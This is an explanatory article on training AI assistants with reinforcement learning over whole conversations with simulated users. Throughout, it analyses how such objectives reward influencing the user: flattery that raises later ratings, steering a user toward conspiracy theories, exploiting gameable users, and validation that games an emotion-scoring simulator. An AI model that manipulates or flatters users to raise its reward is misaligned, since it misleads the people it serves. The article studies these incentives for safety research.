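# Reinforcement learning on whole conversations with simulated users, and the incentive to influence the user

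## Training an assistant on whole conversations with simulated users

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that actions that earn high rewards become more likely. Developers of AI assistants use it late in training, once a language model can already follow instructions, to make its answers more useful and more pleasant to read. For most of the short history of this training, each reply was scored separately, but researchers increasingly train assistants on complete conversations in which a second language model, the user simulator, writes the user's messages. Researchers at Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Meta have all published methods for training on whole conversations since the start of 2025.

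Training on whole conversations is mostly meant to make the assistant more useful. A good assistant sometimes asks a question now in order to give a better answer later, and single-reply training gives little credit for that. But the user's mood, beliefs and preferences may also change during a conversation in response to the assistant. If later turns count towards the reward, the assistant can get more reward by changing them early on.

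### From single replies to conversations

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The policy is a rule for switching the heater on or off given the current temperature. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Each decision changes the temperature on which the next decision is based.

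For an assistant, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and an episode is one complete conversation. Training aims to maximise the expected total reward over the episode,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ,

where r₁ is the reward in the first turn, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. The horizon is the number of turns whose reward counts when the training procedure judges a reply.

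Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces this to a single step. A reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and the assistant then practises on prompts from a fixed dataset. Lambert notes that the reply does not determine the next prompt, so an episode usually consists of one prompt and one reply, which is a horizon of one. Training therefore doesn't account for how a reply affects the user's next message.

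Putting longer conversations into the dataset does not change this by itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, note that most existing methods treat the earlier turns as fixed context and train only the next reply. Their method plays out the entire conversation, so each of the model's replies becomes context for later ones. They wanted to fix models' tendency to guess too early when a user reveals a question piece by piece, and then fail to recover from the guess. The model received a reward of 1 at the end for a correct answer, or for declining to answer when the question was still missing a necessary piece. Its score on piecemeal questions rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of the score on the same questions asked all at once.

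The same reasoning applies to tasks whose results are harder to check. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to write an engaging article. An assistant trained on single replies may draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not fit together. Asking the user about tone would have earned little reward at the time but improved the article. The method scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation might continue and averaging the scores of those continuations. It looks only a few turns ahead to save computation, and in experiments on document editing, looking further ahead (up to three turns) generally helped. The method also seems to have helped real users. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time users spent fell by 10.4%. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to lengthen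 the horizon, even if they have no interest in manipulating users.

### One training step

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe a training loop simple enough to follow from start to finish.

Suh and colleagues took their starting scenarios from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and had a language model summarise what each user was trying to achieve, such as making a text more concise. The simulator receives this summary as a hidden goal, which the assistant does not see, much as a real user's first message only partly expresses their purpose. In most versions of the experiment, the real user's first message opens the conversation.

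The assistant replies, and the simulator reads the exchange and writes the next user message. They alternate until the simulator produces an end-of-conversation marker or the conversation reaches five turns, a limit that 91% of WildChat conversations fall within. Two other language models then read the conversation and the hidden goal, and each rates helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two ratings is the reward for the episode.

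Suh and colleagues turn that number into a change in the policy using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Here, the assistant has five conversations from the same opening, which differ because both models choose their words with some randomness. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each conversation's score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the five conversations score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the best conversation gets a value of roughly +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the middle one zero. The algorithm makes the replies in above-average conversations more likely and those in below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how much credit a single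 update gives for moving away from the old policy.

The comparison is fair only if the conversations start from the same conditions. When Suh and colleagues gave their simulator different personas, they kept the persona the same within each group, because an impatient user would otherwise lower the score of a good reply.

Two features of this arithmetic affect the incentive to influence the user. First, it contains no information about why one conversation scored higher than another. The assistant may have solved the problem better, or the user may have become easier to please. Second, every reply in an episode shares the credit because the episode has a single score. If the first reply put the user in an agreeable mood, it gets credit for that mood's effect on the following four turns.

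Developers can divide the credit among individual turns. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built training environments that give a reward in each turn and tried several ways of using it. Counting only a turn's own reward often left too little signal, and training collapsed. Another option, reward-to-go, credits each turn with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns, which favours early moves that make later success possible. In their experiments, how they scored the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit among turns. Whole-conversation scoring and reward-to-go both make the credit for an early reply depend on what the user does later.

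Many training setups also subtract a penalty when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as. Lambert describes this penalty as the most common addition to the objective. It limits how far the assistant can go in pursuit of any reward. Qian and colleagues left it out to encourage exploration.

### Why the user is simulated

Training uses simulated users because it needs a great many conversations, and real people are slow and expensive. Suh and colleagues add that a half-trained model may behave badly, and with a simulator no person is exposed to it. GRPO also needs several conversations from the same starting point, which people cannot really provide, because someone who has already had the conversation several times does not begin the next one in the same state.

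The idea is older than large language models. In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert treated the design of a dialogue system as a sequential decision problem that a learning algorithm could solve. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) explains that recorded conversations were not enough for this, because the collections were too small and might not contain the best strategy. Researchers usually trained a model of the user on the recordings and let the system practise on that model. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues instead built a simulated user without recordings. It had a randomly generated goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and a stack of things still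 to say. The system trained on some 60,000 simulated dialogues, earning 20 points for success and losing one for every turn, and then completed 145 of 160 dialogues with 40 human participants. It could influence the simulated user very little, because that user had no mood and gave no ratings, although it could drop a requirement, for instance on learning that no bar matched. More than a decade later, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still described the gap between simulators and people as the main limitation of the approach.

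Language models, which write fluent text, replaced the hand-written rules, and developers use them in two ways. A role-playing simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user. Wu and colleagues wrote instructions, which Suh and colleagues reused, telling the model to stay in character, put in little effort, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. Role-playing is the most common choice and needs no human data. A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on real users' messages, so that it learns to continue a conversation from the user's side. The argument for fine-tuning is that models trained to be helpful assistants tend to play users who are too cooperative and too explicit. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on about 269,000 WildChat conversations. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) also trained theirs on people's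 own reports of why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply, so that it writes a private thought before each public message.

### The simulator's two jobs

A user simulator can do two quite different things in training, and discussions of simulated users often run them together.

The simulated user is always part of the environment. In reinforcement learning terms, Suh and colleagues call the user the transition function, because the user determines what situation the assistant faces next, given the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. In the thermostat example, the physics of the room determines the next situation.

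The simulator may also be a source of reward, if the score depends on how the simulated user feels, what it believes or how it rates the assistant. But the reward can come from elsewhere. Suh and colleagues use an external judge, a separate model that scores the conversation. Phan and colleagues keep the simulator fixed while the assistant trains and take the reward from the task. Qian and colleagues mostly use fixed rules to check whether the assistant has completed the task, but one of their eight environments is about persuasion, where there is no correct answer to check. Success in that environment means a change in the simulated user's attitude.

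| Training setup | Source of the user's messages | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Pieces of a prepared question, in a set order | Automatic check of the final response |
| Wu and colleagues | Role-playing simulator | Task success, a penalty for length and an external judge |
| Suh and colleagues | Role-playing or fine-tuned simulator | Two external judges |
| Phan and colleagues | Fine-tuned simulator | Task reward |
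| Qian and colleagues, most environments | Role-playing simulator | Mostly fixed rules for task completion |
| Qian and colleagues, persuasion | Role-playing simulator | Change in the simulated user's attitude |

At one extreme, the setup of Li and colleagues has a long horizon, but the next piece of the question arrives whatever the assistant has written, so there is no user to influence. At the other extreme, in the persuasion environment, influence is the task itself. The setups in between are harder to classify. An external judge removes the simulated user's opinion from the score, but the simulator still writes half of the conversation the judge reads, and a user who has stopped objecting may well make the assistant look better.

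The field also seems to be moving towards simulated users with more internal states that an assistant could change. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders existing work from cooperative users to vague ones to emotional ones, with reward models that expand to capture each new layer of behaviour.

### Influence and manipulation

A user's cognitive state consists of the mood, beliefs, preferences and anything else in them that affects how they judge a reply. Influence is the difference between that state and what it would have been without the assistant. For training, it matters only that a simulated user's later messages and ratings shift in response to earlier replies, not whether the simulator has moods or beliefs in any deeper sense.

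Much influence on users is welcome. When a student learns why dividing by a fraction gives a larger number, the lesson has changed a belief, as it was meant to. Suh and colleagues cite work that trains a tutoring assistant this way, with a language model playing the student. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, see no reason to prevent changes in people's preferences that come from good arguments or evidence.

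Manipulation is influence that is hidden or exploits a weakness, and that works around the user's judgement. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a subscription, and the assistant invents a discount that expires in ten minutes to leave the customer no time to think. The customer's preference changes, as the user's does in the lesson, so a reward that measures only the size of the change does not distinguish the two cases. An influence incentive exists when every policy that maximises the training objective influences the user. This is not in itself proof of a fault, because the influence could be teaching or manipulation. Which one results depends on what the objective rewards and which methods work on the simulator.

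In the training loop above, influencing the user increases the assistant's reward only if the benefit arrives before the conversation ends. The next episode starts with a fresh scenario, and the simulator carries nothing over, so an assistant that made its users dependent on it over several weeks would get no extra reward for it. The boundary between conversations is weaker outside the simulation, because people come back, and developers may train the next version on conversations with users whom the previous version has changed. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced distributional shift when an algorithm's behaviour changes its own future inputs. They showed in toy environments that adding an outer training loop can expose an incentive to cause this shift, even in learners meant to optimise only the immediate reward.

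## Why the objective rewards changing the user

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays fixed, which suits a thermostat because a room two degrees off target is equally bad at any hour. But a fixed function is less suited to a person, because the same joke may please a user at the start of a conversation and irritate them once they start worrying about a deadline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to people whose judgement changes, including cases where the AI system causes the change.

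### A user whose judgement can change

Carroll and colleagues call their extension a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). For a conversation, it has these parts:

- the states s, which describe the situation outside the user's head, such as the messages so far and the progress of the task;
- the user's possible cognitive states θ;
- the actions a, which are the assistant's possible replies;
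- a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next situation and the user's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the reply;
- a family of reward functions R(s, a, s′; θ), one for each cognitive state, which give the score that a user in state θ would award to reply a in situation s when it leads to situation s′.

The transition is joint because one reply can change both the situation and the user. For example, explaining a bug may fix the program and also make the user more confident. Some recent work models the user's state explicitly. The dialogue system in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) estimates the user's motivational state, predicts the next one and chooses its reply accordingly. Its predictions were right about 61% of the time in the opening turns and 76% after the tenth. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether models keep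 up with changing preferences, defines the reward for a reply as its fit with the user's current state.

In a DR-MDP, any step can be scored by the user's preferences in any cognitive state. These preferences can conflict. For example, a sober person can say how they want a friend to treat them when they get drunk, then disagree once they are drunk. To score a whole conversation, a developer therefore has to choose which state's preferences to use for each turn.

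Under real-time reward, the user judges each turn in the state they are in at that moment:

U_RT = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ).

Under final reward, the user judges every turn from the state in which the conversation leaves them:

U_final = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_end).

Both sums run from the first turn to the horizon H. Carroll and colleagues loosely match them to ways of training a chatbot. If users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and training adds up these ratings over the conversation, the objective resembles real-time reward. If users rate the whole conversation once at the end, it resembles final reward. Ordinary single-reply training has a horizon of one if each step is a whole reply. But each step can also be a small piece of text within the reply. The rater judges the reply only after reading all the pieces, and by then the opening lines may have flattered the rater. Under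 this definition, single-reply training also resembles final reward, which may help explain why models trained on single replies flatter people.

### The conspiracy example

The main example in the paper concerns Bob, who may be in a natural state or an influenced one. At each step, an AI system either does nothing, which keeps Bob in his natural state or returns him to it, or shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state. Bob's scores depend on his state:

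| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to come to believe them, but once he believes them he always wants more. If he starts in his natural state and the system maximises real-time reward, doing nothing is better over one step, earning 10 against −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 against 0, because the believer's reward of 100 only cancels the initial −100. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories throughout earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. At every longer horizon, the optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

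Under final reward, a single step is enough to create an incentive to influence Bob. Once influenced, he gives the step that influenced him a reward of 100, while he would have given 10 for being left alone.

### What counts as influence

To compare a user with how they would have been without the assistant, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π₀, which always takes a "do nothing" action. Under this policy the user passes through some sequence of cognitive states, with some probability for each possible sequence. A policy π influences the user if it changes those probabilities:

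P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π) ≠ P(θ₁, …, θ_H | π₀).

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that maximises it. If even one of these policies did not influence the user's development, a developer could choose it and still get the maximum reward.

This definition is broader than some earlier ones. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses instrumental control incentives, which exist when controlling a variable would itself help a system towards its objective. Carroll and colleagues also count side effects. They give the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for acting as randomly as possible. Random behaviour might well change the user, and if it does, every optimal policy influences them, even though the change itself brings no reward. An influence incentive in this sense is a prediction about what happens to users if the optimisation succeeds, and it does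 not require the system to intend anything.

### A worked example with flattery

The incentive does not depend on numbers as extreme as Bob's. Suppose a user shares a business plan with an assistant. If the first reply is candid and points out a problem, the user rates it 0.6 and stays sober. If the first reply is flattering, the user rates it only 0.5 because it is less useful, but is elated for the rest of the conversation. From the second turn on, the assistant gives the same help in both cases. A sober user rates that help 0.6, and an elated user rates it 0.9.

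| Turns that count | Total after a candid opening | Total after a flattering opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The best policy is candour in a one-turn conversation, but flattery over two or more turns. In these longer conversations, real-time reward creates an influence incentive if "doing nothing" would have left the user sober. Flattery gives the user slightly worse help in the first turn and the same help afterwards.

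Suppose GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, compares five three-turn conversations about the plan, one that opens with flattery and four that are candid. The flattering conversation scores 2.3 and the candid ones score 1.8 each, so the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.2. GRPO then gives the flattering conversation a value of +2 and each candid one −0.5. The update therefore makes the flattering opening more likely, even though the user liked it less than candour when they read it.

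Discounting later rewards removes the incentive to flatter only if the discount is steep. Over three turns, flattery earns more discounted reward when 0.3γ + 0.3γ² is greater than 0.1, which is true once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.26. In an endless conversation, the threshold is 0.25. To remove the incentive in this example, a developer would have to value reward on the next turn at roughly a quarter of reward on the current one, which would also remove much of the credit for a useful clarifying question.

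If only the last rating counts, flattery scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6, in any conversation of two or more turns, because its slightly lower first-turn rating isn't counted. Final reward is slightly different because the user looks back and rates all the turns. If elation adds 0.3 to every rating, the elated user gives the flattering turn 0.8, and flattery leads by 2.6 to 1.8 over three turns and even by 0.8 to 0.6 over one.

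### When influence must pay off

Flattery costs 0.1 once and gains 0.3 in every later turn, so a long enough conversation always favours it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 applies under these conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, actions and policies to consider, and nothing happens by chance.
- The user has two possible cognitive states, an original one, θ_A, and a changed one, θ_B.
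- The user moves from θ_A to θ_B only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a particular situation, which it is able to reach.
- The user can never go back to θ_A.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per turn that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s with the user in state θ. Let s₁ be the opening situation and s′ the situation just after the influencing action. The theorem says that if there is a policy π and a number ε > 0 with

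r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₁, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π_A that never change the user, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for a sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed user can give higher ratings on average than the best non-influencing policy could ever get from the original user, influence is optimal in a long enough conversation.

The proof compares every non-influencing policy π with one that goes straight to the influencing action and then behaves like π. Getting there may lose a lot of reward, but it takes a fixed number of turns, so the loss doesn't affect the long-run average. The advantage of influence grows with every further turn and eventually exceeds the loss. Because there are finitely many non-influencing policies, a single horizon can be long enough for this to hold for all of them.

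Most real conversations don't meet the theorem's conditions, because moods fade, people respond unpredictably, and few changes are permanent. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the incentive can exist without them. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone, yet the system still has an incentive to influence him. If the elation in the flattery example lasted only one turn, flattery would still score higher over three turns, by 2.0 to 1.8.

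The theorem also gives no number for "sufficiently long". If influence lowers reward by c in the first turn and raises it by g in each later turn, it raises total reward once the number of turns, H, exceeds 1 + c/g. Flattery needs two turns. Influencing Bob needs three, because it lowers reward by 110 compared with doing nothing and then raises it by 90 per step. If elation raised later ratings by only 0.02, flattery would need seven turns, and a training setup that stops after five, like that of Suh and colleagues, would never reward it. Whether training rewards influence therefore depends on the size of the user's response as well as the length of the conversation.

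### Longer horizons work in several directions

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short or long horizons were safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes six turns to win a user's trust and then exploit it, an assistant can't do so in training conversations that last only three turns. The same limit applies to welcome influence, such as teaching a difficult concept.

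A longer horizon also gives the assistant time to benefit from influencing the user, as in the flattery example. The assistant gives up some reward while it influences the user, and needs enough turns afterwards to recover it.

But some influence increases reward only in the short run, and a longer horizon also counts the reward lost later. The standard example is clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that maximises only the next click chooses clickbait, but counting later clicks gives it a reason not to. This was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

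One constructed case in the paper combines all three effects. Influencing the user takes two steps and loses 10 points in each. It then earns 9 points, and the reward falls by 1 point with each further step. A policy that leaves the user alone earns 1 point per step. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. With two to five steps, it is possible but scores lower than leaving the user alone. It is optimal from six to fifteen steps, but from sixteen on, the declining rewards make it the worse choice again. A developer who tested horizons of four and twenty would find no incentive at either and could wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

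Different kinds of influence have different thresholds, so there may be no safe horizon length. A horizon long enough to remove clickbait could make it worthwhile to build an addictive habit. Long horizons also end. In the clickbait example, the best policy for a fixed-length episode serves ordinary news until the last step and then serves clickbait, because the reader's disillusionment arrives after scoring has stopped. Simulated conversations end too, so the assistant is not penalized for anything the user would regret the next morning.

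The length of the horizon isn't always obvious. Carroll and colleagues show that if a recommender always picks the item with the best predicted long-term result, and its developers keep retraining it on its own data, it can end up with the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Wu and colleagues evaluate one reply at a time, but their method's horizon is the length of the continuation they simulate.

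### The incentive is part of the stated objective

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. They were mainly concerned with hidden incentives, for instance in a news recommender trained to consider only the next click. Such a system could do better by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, but it would not learn to do so unless some change to the training revealed the incentive.

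Whole-conversation training makes the incentive to influence the user explicit. The objective adds up later rewards, which depend on the user's cognitive state, and the assistant's replies affect that state. Krueger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically encourages a system to improve its future inputs to earn more reward. An assistant that opens with flattery accepts a lower score now for a higher one later, just as it does when it asks the kind of clarifying question that developers want to encourage.

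So the incentive can arise without a programming error and without the assistant tampering with the scoring. In the notation above, an external judge removes θ from the reward function but leaves it in the transition function.

### What "doing nothing" means in a conversation

The definition of influence depends on an inaction policy, but an assistant in a conversation has no obvious way to do nothing. Even a blank message will probably annoy the user, which changes the user's state. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also measures an action's effects against a baseline action, so it needs a similar choice.

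The choice of baseline can change whether the same behaviour counts as influence. In the flattery example, the natural baseline is a plain and candid assistant, and flattery then counts as influence. If a developer instead uses the model from before training, and that model already flatters everyone, the best policy over three turns still flatters. But it leaves the user exactly as the baseline would, so by the definition there is no influence incentive. If the baseline is silence, and silence disappoints people, then candour counts as influence too.

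The choice of baseline does not affect what training favours, because the totals of 2.3 and 1.8 do not depend on it. It only affects how we describe the result. With simulated users, a researcher can compare two assistants from the same starting point, but still has to choose which one to use as the baseline.

Another weakness is that the definition is all or nothing. Any difference in the probabilities counts, and nearly every useful answer changes what a user believes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. For an assistant, then, we learn rather little from finding that an incentive exists until someone also measures the size and kind of change.

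### Why training may miss the best policy

An objective creates an influence incentive if the policies that maximise it influence the user, but real training rarely finds a maximising policy. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little data or chance.

The assistant also has to try flattery before training can reinforce it. If all five conversations in a GRPO group open candidly and score 1.8, none differs from the group average, so the group contains no information about flattery. A starting model that flatters in one conversation in a thousand would produce a flattering example in about one group in two hundred.

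*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studied this limit using single replies, scored by a language model that predicted users' satisfaction. Half of the users were gameable, meaning they would rate harmful encouragement highly. In a therapy-style setting, medium-sized models with prior safety training learned little or no harmful encouragement, while two models of the same size without it learned a lot. This is probably because safety training makes harmful replies so rare that the algorithm has few to reinforce. The models could also raise their reward with harmless replies, for example by asking the user a question.

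This protection is hard to verify in advance. Three of the models showed no tendency to exploit gameable users when training began, but one of them later exploited such users more than some smaller models did. In other work, training has also produced manipulative replies that nobody asked for.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects how often the trained model flatters. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a reply by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reply's advantage in total reward. Suppose the starting model flatters 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Training on one turn, where flattery gets 0.1 less reward, lowers the share to about 0.4%. Training on three turns, where it gets 0.5 more, raises the share to about 60%, and training on five turns raises it to more than 99%. A heavier penalty of 0.5 would keep the three-turn share under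 3%, but it would limit increases in useful behaviour in the same way.

### Which influence is legitimate

Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana. A rule based only on the mathematical structure can't treat the two cases differently, because their states, actions, transitions and numbers are identical.

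One fair objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether what Bob comes to believe is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but reply that in practice it will be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people and express it as reward.

A defender of real-time reward who says that Bob is better off as a believer if his total is higher must assume that a score of 100 means the same in both states. Carroll and colleagues give an example that shows the problem with this assumption. In the original state, a person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for influence. In the changed state, the same person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for influence. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, yet over two steps real-time reward favours influence by 25 to 10, because the changed person gives higher scores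 for everything. The elated user in the flattery example likewise rates identical help 0.9 where a sober user gives 0.6.

Bob also can't protect himself by giving the influence an even lower score, such as −1,000. The influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and each would keep choosing more extreme scores to outweigh the other's.

The developer therefore has to decide from outside the model which of the user's states should count. Carroll and colleagues examine several objectives designed to avoid unwanted influence and find that each either still permits some or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. Kanwal and Tran likewise conclude that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's changing preferences count. They also track the user's beliefs about the world separately from preferences, which a single θ combines. This separation would help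 if, for example, an assistant invented a discount that expires in ten minutes, because one could check the customer's belief against the facts without deciding which version of the customer has the better preferences. It would not help with Diana, who may have no false beliefs and simply not want to get off the couch.

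## Rewards based on the simulated user's mood or satisfaction

In the flattery example, the user's mood affected the reward indirectly, by changing how the user rated the assistant's help. Some developers reward the mood itself. Comforting someone has no correct answer that a program could check, so they measure whether the simulated user feels better. In the notation above, the reward is part of the cognitive state θ. If the assistant can improve the user's mood, every optimal policy influences the user, because improving the mood is the task. It is still unclear which ways of improving the mood earn reward, and whether they would also help a real person.

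### How an emotion score becomes a reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained a small language model this way at Tencent. Their user simulator comes from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework that many of the same researchers had built to test how well models handle emotional conversations. A general language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. It receives a persona (name, age, occupation, hobbies, way of speaking), a background story about what has gone wrong, and the general purpose of having a heart-to-heart talk. It also receives a hidden intention, which it must pursue without revealing it. The 500 training scenarios use eight hidden intentions:

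| What the simulated user secretly wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Help to reflect on the incident and grow | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| Someone who listens attentively | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for specific actions | 57 |

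After each reply, the simulator infers what the assistant meant, whether the reply fits the hidden intention, and what the character thinks and feels about it. It then picks a change in emotion between −10 and +10, adds it to a running emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the next message in a matching tone. At 100 the character can say thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score it leaves. Otherwise the conversation stops after at most ten turns. The reward for the episode is the final score divided by 100.

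The assistant was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues told it that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. They tried both GRPO and an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In some runs, the model wrote private reasoning before each reply.

The best version used PPO and private reasoning. Its average final emotion score on the Sentient Benchmark, a set of 100 further SAGE scenarios, rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended at the maximum score rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost little ability in other areas. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6.

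### Learned empathy or learned flattery

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the model's replies throughout training. Praise became much more common, and in the best run "deep empathy" became more than eight times as common. Advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare.

They conclude that the model learned genuine empathy, and the evidence for this is better than one might expect. Early in training, nearly every strategy lowered the simulated user's mood on average, including the empathetic ones, so the simulator did not reward every kind reply. The model still rarely gave advice after training, but the average effect of that advice on mood rose from −4.0 points to above zero, which suggests that the model learned when to offer it. A language model judge also rated the trained models higher on insight, empathy, practical suggestions, adaptability and guiding the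 conversation. The replies that scored best were not simply longer.

But most of this evidence depends on the simulator that supplied the reward. The benchmark uses the same method and, by default, the same language model as that simulator, so a model that learned what this simulator scores highly would also do well on the test. A second test, on everyday chit-chat, extends the same framework. Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives it through set reasoning steps from the persona, the goals and the conversation, but at best this makes the score reproducible. Unlike a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong whatever the grader thinks of it, the emotion score has no standard outside the simulator. Wang and colleagues point out that SAGE scores correlate with established psychological measures of empathy. That is a good reason to use SAGE for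 comparing models, but the correlation may weaken once a model is trained to raise the score.

Ruling out longer replies doesn't rule out flattery, since a compliment can be short. The strategy labels don't rule it out either, because the "deep empathy" category includes personal disclosures that agree with the user's view and stories about the supporter's own life. A language model has no personal past, so at least some replies labeled as deep empathy could be agreement or invention.

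In half of the training scenarios (250 of 500), the simulated user's hidden intention was to get advice, analysis or help with reflecting, yet the model reached high scores while rarely giving advice or analysing problems. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible reason in an appendix, which is that the default simulator may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply doesn't address its goal. A user's needs can also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises reward criteria that stay fixed throughout, and gives the example of a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and finally practical guidance.

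Hiding the user's intention from the assistant may itself encourage validation. Suppose half of the users want to hear that they are blameless and half want honest criticism, and the assistant can't tell them apart. Encouragement raises the first group's mood by 8 points and the second group's by 2. Criticism lowers the first group's mood by 8 points and raises the second group's by 8. On average, encouragement raises mood by 5 points and criticism leaves it unchanged, so training favours encouraging everyone. The real problem is less stark because an assistant can pick up hints as the conversation goes on. Still, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found the effect in a controlled test of empathetic training with hidden goals. The trained model could still distinguish users who were at fault from users who weren't, but it endorsed both more readily, even when users explicitly asked for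 the opposite.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a simulated user's mood, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from understanding the user. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model's empathy with simulated users and language-model judges. Settling the question would require tests with real people.

### A simulated user who is harder to please

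One response is to make the simulator stricter. Wang and colleagues built a version that never reveals its hidden intention and whose mood improves only when a reply addresses that intention. This version was harder to please. When they showed both simulators the same conversations, the default one's emotion score rose after 52.4% of replies and the stricter one's after 33.1%. The stricter simulator also expressed its feelings and needs less clearly.

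Training on the stricter simulator produced worse models:

| Model trained with PPO | Trained on default simulator | Trained on stricter simulator |
|---|---|---|
| With private reasoning, default benchmark | 79.2 | 66.4 |
| With private reasoning, stricter benchmark | 59.6 | 44.7 |
| Without private reasoning, default benchmark | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Without private reasoning, stricter benchmark | 47.7 | 25.9 |

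The models trained on the stricter simulator scored lower even on the stricter benchmark, where they should have scored higher if each model had merely adapted to its training simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from, which fits the earlier point that an algorithm can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. The experiment changed strictness and openness together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the lower scores.

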